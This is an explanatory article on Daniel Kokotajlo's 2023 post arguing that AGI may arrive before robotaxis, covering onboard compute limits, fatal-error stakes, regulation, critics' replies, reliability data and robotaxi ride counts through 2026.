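# Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that AGI is easier than robotaxis

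## The August 2023 post and its argument

*AGI is easier than robotaxis* is a short post that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published on 13 August 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. Kokotajlo argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a program that can do any intellectual work a person can do, could arrive before self-driving taxis. He gave four reasons: a car cannot carry a large neural network, driving errors kill people, robotaxis face more regulation than AI software does, and a company that automated AI research would probably use it to build AGI before it built taxis. He called the post a hot take and said it had taken him an hour.

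Kokotajlo left a doctorate in philosophy to work at AI Impacts and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, two small research organisations. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years of AI. OpenAI hired him a year later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the job restricted how far he could speculate in public. He wrote the robotaxi post while working there. He resigned in 2024 and now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. His later work includes *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

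### Why forecasters compared AGI with self-driving cars

People who argue about when AGI or a similar level of AI will arrive often bring up self-driving cars, because few AI technologies have such a long record of missed dates. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) collected 31 predictions of the year in which cars would drive themselves, the oldest from 1940. By mid-2023, 27 had failed and the other four were not yet due. Tesla's chief executive made eight of the 31.

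Allyn-Feuer and Sanders blamed the slow progress of self-driving cars on the long tail, the many rare situations that together cause most of the difficulty in making a system reliable. "Compared to AGI, self-driving AI is child's play," they wrote, noting that insects cross unfamiliar ground without hitting things and that scientists have taught rats and goldfish to steer. They argued that if about $100 billion of investment had not solved driving, AGI was unlikely to be close. This was one part of a longer argument in which they estimated a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043, on their demanding definition.

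Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, also takes many of his intuitions from cars. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. He said he had thought the technology was very close. He describes the years since as a march of nines. A demo that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before.

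In July 2023, a few weeks before Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reported losing several bets about self-driving cars. In early 2016 he had bet at even odds that self-driving ride sharing would reach 10 US cities by July 2023. Everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made a dozen or so similar bets. He thought the first deployment that might have qualified was in Phoenix in 2022, and he expected reaching ten cities to take at least a couple more years. His probability had been 60% in April 2016 and fell below 50% by 2018. Looking back, he thought the evidence available in 2016 justified 30–40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the technology and the rules were by then mature enough that the exact date looked like a matter of chance.

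Christiano replied that nobody really knows whether driving is an easy AI problem that engineers should solve many years before, say, automated software engineering, as people assume. He did not conclude that AGI must be even further off. Evolution has made humans excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving could be as hard for a machine as an engineer's or a scientist's job, or harder. The idea that what people do without effort may be hardest for machines is usually called Moravec's paradox. He also said that most jobs depend less on constant reliability than driving does. Kokotajlo commented underneath that Christiano had left out one important thing, the size of the neural networks, and he put that point first in the August post.

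### Definitions, and a narrower claim

Kokotajlo defined AGI in the post as a program that is a "drop-in replacement for a human remote worker" and "better than the best humans at every important task" that remote workers can do. He credited this wording to Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster. He counted robotaxis as having arrived when "at least a million fairly normal taxi rides a day" take place "without any human watching ready to take over," excluding rides in special tunnels. He admitted in the comments that he had not chosen the figure of a million very carefully. He meant it to represent a regular, profitable business with no remaining catch.

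The robotaxi threshold rules out a supervisor who watches the ride, whether from the front seat or from an office. It is less clear about remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps a driverless car that requests help or gets stuck. A car could presumably request help once a month and still qualify, but not every few miles, and the definition doesn't set a limit between the two.

The two tests also measure different things. A million rides a day requires factories, permits, depots and paying passengers, whereas AGI in this sense only has to exist in one data centre, at any price. This difference favours AGI arriving first, regardless of how hard each technology is to develop. The performance standard favours robotaxis, however, because AGI must be superhuman and a taxi only has to be good enough to sell rides.

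Kokotajlo's disagreement with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who called driving child's play, is partly about what "AGI" means. They required AGI to perform nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They said explicitly that a program as intelligent as a person but expensive to run would not qualify.

Readers disliked the post, and Kokotajlo added a note at the top saying that he had framed it badly. He wrote that he should have said that people assume AGI is by far the harder problem without thinking through the difficulties of either. In his account, they reason that AGI must be harder because it is more exciting. This claim is weaker than the title because it could be true even if robotaxis are easier.

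Kokotajlo considers two methods. In the direct method, companies build AGI or robotaxis themselves. In the indirect method, they first automate AI research and then use that to build either one. His points about hardware, deaths and regulation mainly concern the direct method.

### The scale advantage

Kokotajlo attributed roughly half of past progress in AI to increases in computing power, and he expected about a hundredfold increase in computation over the next four years. A neural network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. A language model such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, runs in a data centre, and its owner can build a larger successor by buying more graphics processors and networking them together. A car, by contrast, has to carry its computer and power it from the same battery that turns the wheels.

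How much this matters is a question of arithmetic, and Kokotajlo had done it under Christiano's piece, after another reader objected that a chip must use next to nothing compared with the motor. He took a Tesla chip that draws 36 watts and a Model 3 battery that holds 55 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and he assumed that ten hours of driving, at perhaps 30 miles an hour, would empty it:

- The chip uses 36 W × 10 h = 0.36 kWh, which is about 0.65% of the battery.
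- A network ten times as large uses 3.6 kWh. The increase is 3.24 kWh, or about 6% of the range.
- A network a hundred times as large uses 36 kWh, about two-thirds of the battery, and in his words the car "would be crippled."
- If a chip costs $5,000, ten chips in place of one add $45,000 to the price of the car.

He warned that these sums might be "totally confused." They assume that power rises in line with the size of the network, that the car averages 30 miles an hour, and that a chip costs $5,000. They also take a privately owned Tesla as the model for a robotaxi, although the companies running driverless taxis in August 2023 were Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise.

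The 36-watt figure is correct for one chip, but WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, an entry in an online reference on processors, shows that each car's computer contains two. Each chip plans the car's next move independently, and a safety system compares the plans before the car acts. Together the chips draw 72 watts, of which 15 go to the neural processors, the circuits that run the networks. The loss of range depends on which of these figures grows with the size of the network. A car that uses 55 kWh in ten hours draws 5.5 kilowatts on average, so a computer that draws an extra *x* kilowatts reduces its range at the same speed by a fraction *x* / (5.5 + *x*).

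| What grows with the network | Power now | Range lost at 10 times the size | Range lost at 100 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, as Kokotajlo assumed | 36 W | 6% | 39% |
| Both chips | 72 W | 11% | 56% |
| The neural processors only | 15 W | 2% | 21% |

His 6% figure is a reasonable middle estimate. The network that is a hundred times larger would be a significant burden under any interpretation, though a car that loses a fifth of its range is still usable.

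The assumption about power is the weakest of the set because it holds only as long as the chips stay the same. When Tesla moved to this computer from the previous one, power rose by about 25%, from 57 watts to 72, while the number of camera frames it could process each second rose 21-fold. Tesla had switched to a chip of its own design, so such a large jump may not recur, but it shows that processing speed can grow much faster than power use. Kokotajlo also recalled a Tesla talk in which the computer had to stay under 100 watts because of concern about range. WikiChip instead attributes the limit to the need to fit the old computer's slot and stay within its power and cooling limits. Tesla has since allowed more power. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* quotes the label on the next model's housing, 16 volts at 10 amps, or 160 watts.

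Kokotajlo did not find 6% alarming. In the same comment he wondered whether Tesla was making a mistake by not accepting it, since a tenfold larger network might add a nine or two of reliability. He then suggested that the real obstacle might be the price of the chips, but his only support for this was his assumed figure of $5,000. For the tenfold step, the post's claim of "crippling hardware constraints" therefore rests on a guess about cost. Battery limits give the claim much support only at the hundredfold step.

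Kokotajlo's argument is stronger on memory than on electricity. Touretzky (2022), in *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, reported that the networks in the car had one billion parameters in total. The chip multiplies 8-bit numbers, so each parameter takes up about one byte, and all of them take up about one gigabyte. Ten billion parameters would need about ten gigabytes, but each chip can have at most about eight and a half, so Tesla would have to replace the computer in every car already on the road.

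Kokotajlo made much the same point a few months later in the discussion under *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, where he called the limit on computing inside the car his main argument. Another participant asked why the need to profit from subscriptions wouldn't restrict GPT-4 as tightly. Kokotajlo answered that people were already paying for GPT-4, although it was far too large to run in a Tesla. He added that an AI company could train something even bigger and hope it paid for itself later, but he thought rebuilding a fleet of cars with computers 10 to 100 times as large was laughable.

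The best-known line of the post compares Tesla's network to the brain of an ant. Kokotajlo wrote that ants bump into things all the time, and that there were reasons to think such a small network could never drive as well as a person, however long it trained. The comparison is loose. An ant has about 250,000 neurons, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure, so a billion parameters come to 4,000 per neuron. The sizes match only if one counts parameters as connections between neurons and gives each of the ant's neurons thousands of them. In *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* a commenter counted operations per second instead and arrived at the brain of a mouse. Neither count shows how large a brain safe driving requires, and the post answers that question with an intuition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had used ants to support the opposite conclusion, that moving around without collisions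 must be easy if ants get about with so few neurons. But walking into a twig doesn't harm an ant, so ants can get about without avoiding collisions.

### Fatal errors and regulation

A serious mistake by a robotaxi has a good chance of killing someone, so Kokotajlo thought that companies had to develop their cars with at most one or two deaths. He compared this to DeepMind training AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, under a rule that would end the project after the tenth lost game. Programs that learn by trial and error have to make many mistakes to improve. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree with him about this mechanism. They note that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games, played 44 million games in nine hours, while Waymo had been at work for 14 years, largely because practice on real roads is slow and expensive.

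Companies can make up some of the difference with simulated driving and recordings from real cars. Tesla also has customers who supervise its software as it drives, which a participant in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* raised with Kokotajlo as a counterexample. He partly agreed, but said that most of what Tesla collects are cases in which a driver took over and no crash followed, and that nervous drivers take over unnecessarily all the time. He guessed that Tesla had fewer than a hundred recorded cases in which the software caused a crash. He ranked the argument about learning from errors below the one about hardware.

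Most of an AGI's tasks, by contrast, allow for mistakes. A program that sends an awkward message can apologise, and one that makes a typing error in its code can fix it. Kokotajlo imagined a world in which cars and people were indestructible, as in a video game, and bounced off each other. Robotaxis would probably exist there already, and trips might take 20% longer because of crashes but would cost far less. Conversely, if a company had to close down any chatbot that threatened or insulted more than ten users, every chatbot ever released would have been closed down, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

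The example works because it makes mistakes less serious without changing the car, its software or the streets, and most of the problem seems to go away. As evidence, it is no stronger than the reader's agreement that robotaxis would exist in such a world. The argument also doesn't fully match Kokotajlo's definition of AGI. He said that *most* remote tasks tolerate errors and that errors are very rarely catastrophic, but his AGI must beat the best humans at *every* important remote task, including the rare ones that don't tolerate errors.

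On regulation, he pointed out that a company with a million robotaxis to deploy has to satisfy a public and officials who reasonably fear that the cars will kill people. In August 2023, a company that built AGI and connected it to the internet would not even have had to report it. He also made what he called a cynical prediction, that AGI would face more red tape in future but still less than robotaxis. The choice of tests also contributes to this difference, because the robotaxi threshold counts rides on public roads, which require permits, while AGI would pass its test before anyone outside the laboratory had used it.

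### The number of skills, and the indirect method

Kokotajlo looked for an advantage for robotaxis as large as those he had found for AGI, and found one candidate. Driving requires *N* skills, and AGI requires a much larger number, *M*. Even if most of the AGI skills are easier than driving, at least a few are probably harder, and a program isn't an AGI until it has mastered all of them.

A toy model, which is not in the post, illustrates the force of this point. If AGI requires *M* skills, driving requires *N*, and the difficulty of every skill is drawn at random from the same distribution, the hardest skill belongs to AGI with probability *M* / (*M* + *N*). With 990 skills for AGI and 10 for driving, that is 99%. Rejecting the conclusion requires assuming that driving skills tend to be harder, which is in effect the argument about fatal errors. Kokotajlo was not yet confident and wanted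 to think the matter through further.

He put more weight on a different reply. He argued that companies will automate the *M* skills used in AI research and development long before they automate the rest, and that progress will then accelerate. They could use the resulting systems and training methods to build AGI, or robotaxis, very quickly. He regarded this indirect method as the default path. It also weakens the objection, because driving need only be compared with the work of an AI laboratory rather than with everything that remote workers do.

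Kokotajlo thought none of the tasks in that work was harder than driving safely. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about forming new concepts, having original insights and understanding machine-learning papers, and in the comments he added intuition about which experiments are worth running to these possible exceptions. His evidence was that ChatGPT and Copilot, a coding assistant, were already making programmers somewhat faster, and that AI systems had begun to write useful code and comment intelligently on research papers. He said he would have had much more sympathy for the objection four years earlier. But replacing a research team requires far more than speeding up a programmer, and he relied on his own judgement of the tasks to conclude that AI could do the rest.

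The argument's remaining step is that a company that had automated AI research would use it to pursue AGI rather than robotaxis, which Kokotajlo found "pretty plausible". Robotaxis would still need permits and physical vehicles, and the rewards for AGI would be far greater. No such company existed, so there was no evidence of how one would behave, but the guess is a natural one because the company would already be building AI. AI research is also remote work, so a program that could do all of it would be a good part of the way to AGI as the post defines it.

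## Objections, replies and the implications for timelines

### Definitions and the growth of Cruise

Kokotajlo had asked readers what advantages robotaxis had that he had missed. Several replied that robotaxis had already arrived first, since driverless Waymo and Cruise cars were carrying passengers in San Francisco and nobody had built AGI. Kokotajlo thought this held AGI to a stricter standard. If he called GPT-4 an AGI, his critics would list the ways it differed from the machines of science fiction, and he would agree with them. But he thought the roughly 500 driverless cars, confined to certain streets and hours, were also far from the robotaxis people had imagined.

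The commenter Kokotajlo was arguing with rejected the parallel. The commenter said that GPT-4 might be an unexpected kind of AGI, one that answers questions but has no drive to do anything, whereas a Waymo car carries passengers without a driver, which is exactly what "robotaxi" had always meant. Kokotajlo replied that GPT-4 could already act as an agent when another program let it run code and browse the web, but neither persuaded the other.

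The complaint is partly justified, because the two tests differ: AGI counts as soon as it exists, while robotaxis count only once they are in mass service. Another commenter suggested comparing both technologies by how much of a job they do with minimal human intervention. By that measure, a driverless taxi in 2023 was probably ahead of GPT-4, which few employers would have used to do a whole job unsupervised.

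Kokotajlo said he would change his mind if the number of self-driving cars were growing tenfold a year, or even doubling. A commenter then passed on data from Matthew Barnett and Jess Riedl in which the cumulative miles of Cruise's cars rose about tenfold a year. Kokotajlo immediately concluded that robotaxis might reach his threshold in 2025, sooner than he had expected. He didn't show his working, but a rough calculation gives the same year. Cruise had about 400 cars. If each gave 20 rides a day, the total was 8,000, and reaching the threshold of a million rides a day would require a 125-fold increase. At tenfold growth a year, that would take 2.1 years, until September 2025. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance by 2027 at the time, and said it was still unclear which would come first.

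Another extrapolation had Cruise's cumulative mileage approaching a trillion miles by the end of 2027. For comparison, American drivers cover about three trillion miles a year. Its author called the extrapolation wildly speculative, and it doesn't fit the growth rate. At tenfold growth a year, a trillion miles at the end of 2027 implies 100 million at the end of 2023, or 250,000 miles for each of the 400 cars. Cumulative mileage also makes a young service's growth look fast, because the total starts near zero and almost any expansion multiplies it.

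Kokotajlo returned to his original view a few months later, after Cruise stopped its driverless service and the New York Times reported how often Cruise staff helped the cars remotely. The reports changed his mind about whether the miles in the mileage data were driverless in the sense he had meant, though they didn't contradict the data itself. The post had never specified how much remote assistance a robotaxi could have.

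### Whether driving requires general intelligence

People drive many millions of miles for each fatal accident, and one commenter wondered whether some of the rare situations that arise over those miles might require general intelligence. A remote operator could handle them. A company could in principle automate the operator, but it would then be doing AGI research. Another commenter attributed a similar view to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. According to the commenter, LeCun thinks that engineers could make cars drive with current AI by writing special rules for an immense number of odd cases, but that reliable driving basically requires a machine that understands the world as a person does.

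If LeCun is right, Kokotajlo's title is nearly true, because robotaxis could not arrive before something close to AGI. The reply in the thread, that a robotaxi only has to drive more safely than typical drivers, therefore counts against Kokotajlo as well. Typical drivers crash because they are inattentive or fail to see something. A car that never makes those mistakes can be safer even if it fails in a few situations that only a general intelligence would handle, provided those failures are rarer than the mistakes it avoids.

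Waymo's later practice lies somewhere between the two positions, because its cars use broader knowledge than steering requires but far less than AGI would have. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together. Its engineers trained the model using Google's Gemini, and it supplies general knowledge in rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lane may be physically clear, but the model can still prompt the car to turn round.

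A different argument starts from the definition of AGI. A program that outdoes the best human remote workers could write the driving software and send a design for the taxi to a factory. Let *A* be the effort of building AGI, *R* the effort of reaching the robotaxi threshold, and *F* the effort that remains once AGI exists, which includes making the cars, testing them and getting permits. If people could build robotaxis at all, then

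*R* ≤ *A* + *F*.

Robotaxis can therefore be harder than AGI by at most *F*, the physical and legal work. This limits the claim in Kokotajlo's title, although *F* is large at a million rides a day, which would require building and licensing 50,000 cars at 20 rides per car. The commenter who raised the point concluded instead that robotaxis could not be *much easier* than AGI. That does not follow, because the inequality would still hold if *R* were a thousandth of *A*.

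### Reliability in office work

Kokotajlo had argued that mistakes are tolerable in most remote work. One commenter replied that employers hire people to handle the few cases that nobody wrote down in advance, and that these are as hard to automate as rare events on the road. The commenter thought that chatbots were already better than the median first-line support agent, but that companies still hesitated to use them because they were poor at judging when to depart from the script or pass a customer on.

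Christiano had considered this in his July 2023 piece and thought people were drawing too much from one example. Even among human jobs, driving has a reputation for depending on vigilance. Most of it is easy, and the skill lies in not failing during the rare dangerous moments. A software engineer can write tests and reconsider before releasing anything, and doesn't have to make a long series of snap judgements that nobody can check. He thought that when exceptional moments matter in such work, they are more often opportunities than chances to make a mistake.

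Karpathy disagrees about software. He told Patel that code in real use has the same problem that slowed self-driving cars, because a single mistake can expose the personal records of hundreds of millions of people. He exempted casual programming, where little depends on the result. In his five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines of reliability, and he considered software the wider problem, since driving is only one of the thousands of things people do. Patel objected that a coding agent doesn't have to go seven years without an error, as a careful driver might. But he then noticed that an agent writing code constantly would produce seven years' worth of human output much faster.

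In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated tasks by how long they take a skilled person. They found that the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are about five times shorter than those it can complete half the time. METR extended the analysis to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). On METR's software tasks, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. If that pattern continues, tasks would have to be about 200 times shorter for 99% reliability than for 50%, and another 14 times shorter for 99.9%. The length AI can handle was doubling every seven months. At that rate, each further nine of reliability on a task of fixed length would take a little over two years.

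METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving software improved by about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement, or one more nine, takes about five and a half years. Software development therefore has its own march of nines, as Karpathy maintains, but each nine arrives more than twice as fast as in driving. METR considers its estimate for any single field noisy, and extending the curve to 99.9% goes well beyond the data. Benchmark tasks are also easier than real ones, and Tesla was not the leading robotaxi company. The comparison supports Christiano on speed but does not explain why driving is slower.

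### The cost of a fleet

A chatbot can also earn money long before it is an AGI. If OpenAI spent $1 billion a year, as one commenter supposed, about four million subscribers who found the program worth $20 a month would cover it. But the fares from a small robotaxi fleet don't cover its running costs, because every city needs a depot, a crew and remote operators however few cars it has.

According to New York Times figures that Kokotajlo quoted second-hand, General Motors was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, and each car cost $150,000 to $200,000. At that price, 50,000 cars would cost $7.5 billion to $10 billion. Patel made the same point to Karpathy two years later, saying that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. He thought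 Waymo still had few cars mainly because they were not economical.

Imperfect AI can also be used first where failures do little harm. A participant in a related discussion suggested starting in closed warehouses and mines with no people in them, then moving to harder uses as the error rate fell, whereas a car company needs a nearly perfect system before it earns anything.

These are good reasons to expect general AI to attract investment sooner and more steadily than robotaxis, but they do not make AGI technically easier. A product worth $20 a month can be very far from outperforming the best human at every remote task, and early revenue does not guarantee that more spending will solve the remaining problems.

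### Network size since 2023

Kokotajlo partly withdrew his comparison with ants within days, admitting that ants, so to speak, seemed to be driving cars fairly well. By August 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, said that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods, and that a car has no refresh button. Waymo had tried networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, but found that these alone did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates.

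Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the main network proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and radar supplement the cameras. Waymo also regards driverless miles as irreplaceable, because simulation and human supervision can hide problems. As Axios pointed out, Waymo has a long head start on these standards, and faster progress in AI could still prove the company wrong. But they are all precautions against rare, costly errors, so Waymo's account supports the stakes advantage. If model size were the main obstacle, a model with trillions of parameters should be safe enough once it fitted in the car, and Thirumalai denies that.

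In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters to predict how road users move and to plan the car's path. They used data from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Prediction error fell as a power law with training compute, much as it does for language models, and failures in simulated driving fell too. The best number of parameters grew as *C*^0.63 and the best number of training examples as *C*^0.44, where *C* is training compute. With 100 times as much compute, the best network is therefore about 18 times as large and trained on about 8 times as many examples.

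The absolute size of the driving networks is awkward for Kokotajlo's argument. With the same training compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and it required much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving depends less on stored knowledge and more on spatial reasoning. They conclude that cars can benefit directly from more training, because the networks are small enough to run onboard. Even their largest network had about a ninth of the parameters that Tesla's cars were running in 2022. However, the study covers only forecasting and planning. Its networks received a ready-made list of objects, positions and traffic lights, so the study doesn't show how large a network must be to interpret camera images.

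Size still limits which models Waymo can put in a car. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run on its vehicles, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, and reports that the smaller models keep most of the benefit. Waymo also says its vision-language models are too slow to control a car in real time, so it feeds their output to a faster network that does the driving. Speed is a different limit from the ones Kokotajlo worried about, which were electricity and the price of chips. A car that has to react within a fraction of a second would have trouble using a very large network even if both were free.

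Tesla has enlarged its networks faster than Kokotajlo expected. In the post he guessed that a network a hundred times larger would be impossible for at least a decade. Tesla began installing its next computer, AI4, in March 2023, five months before he wrote. In October 2025 it released software with a network ten times larger, according to the online compilation *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) / Autopilot*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised this tenfold increase, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla to roll out FSD v14 in ~6 weeks with 10X parameters*, although Not a Tesla App reported that earlier release notes had indicated a threefold increase. In April 2026 Musk promised another tenfold increase for the next major version, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026).

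The computer after that, AI5, is a bigger step, with an expected 8 to 10 times the computing power of AI4 and about 9 times the memory (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip*).

| Tesla computer | In new cars | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW3 | before AI4 | up to about 8.5 GB per chip | 72 W |
| AI4 | from March 2023 | about 16 GB | 160 W on the label |
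| AI5 | volume production planned for mid-2027 | about 144 GB | up to about 800 W |

Only four years after the post, AI5 would have room for more than a hundred times the billion parameters of 2022, at one byte per parameter. But memory capacity doesn't determine speed, and AI5 should read data from memory only about five times as fast as AI4. Under the driving conditions Kokotajlo assumed, drawing 800 watts would also cut the car's range by about 12%, double the loss he had estimated for a tenfold increase in network size.

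Kokotajlo was right that a company cannot easily upgrade cars it has already sold. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 Tesla's latest software ran only on its AI4 computer, and owners of cars with the older HW3 computer had to wait. New chips also arrive late. Musk said in 2024 that AI5 would be in cars by the second half of 2025, but it was delayed, so Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, has to launch on AI4, according to Electrek (2026). Part of the scale advantage remains, because companies can train and run larger models in data centres than in cars and can replace them sooner. But the evidence since 2023 gives little support to the idea that small networks held robotaxis back.

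### What slow robotaxis imply about AGI

*If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI should master driving early on the way from video games to everything else, because driving is one narrow task. If AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035, its author thought, some company would probably have built a car by 2023 that could drive wherever and whenever a typical person can. The author took the absence of such a car as evidence that AGI was further off.

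The strength of that evidence depends on how likely self-driving cars were to fall short if AGI is near, compared with if it isn't. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, and thinks the cars had a 10% chance of still falling short in 2023 if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The cars' failure should then reduce the 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or 14%. Kokotajlo's argument is a reason to raise the 10%. If the cars are slow to arrive because crashes kill people, regulators are cautious and onboard computers are small, they would probably be slow to arrive even if AGI is near. With 50% in place of 10%, the estimate falls only to 45%, and with 60% it stays at 50%.

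Kokotajlo's four reasons, however good, only bring the estimate back towards the 50% it started from. It would rise above 50% only if slow progress on robotaxis were more likely in a world with early AGI, but the obstacles he lists for cars would exist whether or not AGI came early. The case for expecting AGI soon therefore has to rest on other arguments, such as his separate claim that AI was beginning to automate AI research. Likewise, when the Cruise figures briefly convinced him that robotaxis were easier than he had thought, he had little reason to expect AGI any earlier.

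A commenter made a related criticism of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who had also argued that computers were far too weak to learn driving, even with algorithms as good as the brain's. If that is right, the lack of computing power already explains why self-driving cars are late, and the delay cannot also be counted as evidence of another obstacle to AGI.

Part of the critics' inference still holds if the long tail is a general feature of machine learning, as Christiano thought it was, at least in part. His main lesson from his lost bets was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much wider than benchmarks suggest, and he expected the same gap throughout the field. He lowered his forecasts only slightly as a result. In July 2023 he still gave roughly a 30% chance that, within ten years, AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

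## Robotaxi service from 2023 to 2026

### The end of Cruise

On 10 August 2023, three days before Kokotajlo published his post, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise lost that permission within three months. On 2 October, a human-driven car in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

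California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting what had happened. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later, and in 2024 it admitted sending federal investigators a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. A later California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state.

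Kokotajlo briefly expected a million rides a day in 2025 because Cruise was growing tenfold a year. That growth ended, and Waymo has carried most American robotaxi passengers since.

### Waymo's ride counts

Waymo releases a round number every few months. It gave one when it announced a $16 billion investment (Waymo, 2026), and techyes' *Waymo funding round series c amount alphabet* (2024), a reposted news report, has an earlier one. The other numbers come from Sacra, which researches private companies, and FutureSearch, a forecasting site that tracks Waymo's statements.

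| Date | Paid rides a week | Rides a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 14,000 | techyes |
| Early 2025 | about 200,000 | 29,000 | Sacra |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 36,000 | FutureSearch |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 | 57,000 | Waymo |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 71,000 | FutureSearch |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" | at least 71,000 | FutureSearch |

In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana told Bloomberg that the company would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal. A million is a seventh of the robotaxi threshold. The public figure stayed at half a million from March to November, and Alphabet gave no weekly number with its results in July or October. FutureSearch estimates the true figure is between 550,000 and 700,000 and thinks Waymo is very unlikely to reach a million by December.

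Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gave a much higher estimate of about 4 million rides a month nationwide, or over 900,000 a week. Herger scaled this up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has just under a third of Waymo's cars. But the state regulator's count for all of California, including Los Angeles, was only slightly above 1.4 million even in Waymo's busiest month, so the 1.4 million is probably a statewide figure. In that case, the method gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or 570,000 a week.

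Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to the regulator's data, which are the most reliable available (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is about 51,000 a day, or 357,000 a week, and 50% more than a year earlier. In July and August, the weekly average was about 288,000, and the third-quarter total was 3% below the second quarter's. Hubbard links the dip to Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways from May to late July, after several had driven into construction zones.

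California had about 56% of Waymo's cars in September, going by the fleet sizes Herger lists. If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo was giving about 630,000 rides a week nationally, or 90,000 a day. This estimate is probably a little high, since cars in newly opened cities are likely to carry fewer passengers, but it falls within FutureSearch's range.

### Other operators and the world total

The Chinese search company Baidu runs Apollo Go, the largest robotaxi service outside the United States. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, and it was active in 30 cities by October, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that orders for Apollo Go's fully driverless service in Shenzhen rose about 170% that quarter, and that it doubled its fleet in Dubai. It was still testing in London.

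Apollo Go's distance driven allows a rough estimate of its rides. Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles for 4.08 million rides, or about 13 kilometres per ride, including driving without passengers. At the same ratio, Apollo Go's 34 million kilometres correspond to 2.6 million rides in the quarter, or 28,000 a day. The true number could be much higher or lower. Chinese city trips may be shorter, and Baidu's total includes test driving and combines cars with and without staff on board.

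Most of Tesla's rides don't count towards the threshold. In February 2026 the company said it had about 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, but Molla notes that most of them had human drivers. Waymo had more than 2,500 driverless cars. Even if every Tesla had given 20 rides a day, the total would have been 10,000 a day, with only a minority driverless. Tesla began building its Cybercab in small numbers in April, but by mid-June the cars were not yet carrying passengers.

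Waymo and Apollo Go together therefore provide roughly 120,000 driverless rides a day. Smaller operators include Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide. If the smaller operators together match Apollo Go, which is a guess, the world total is about 150,000 rides a day, or 15% of the threshold.

### How often people help the cars

Kokotajlo's definition excludes any ride that a person monitors, ready to take over. Waymo's remote assistants have a more limited role. They help when a car meets a scene it cannot interpret, such as cones that might close one lane or two. The car sends a question, and an assistant answers it or suggests a path. Waymo says the car controls its own steering and braking throughout and can reject the suggestion.

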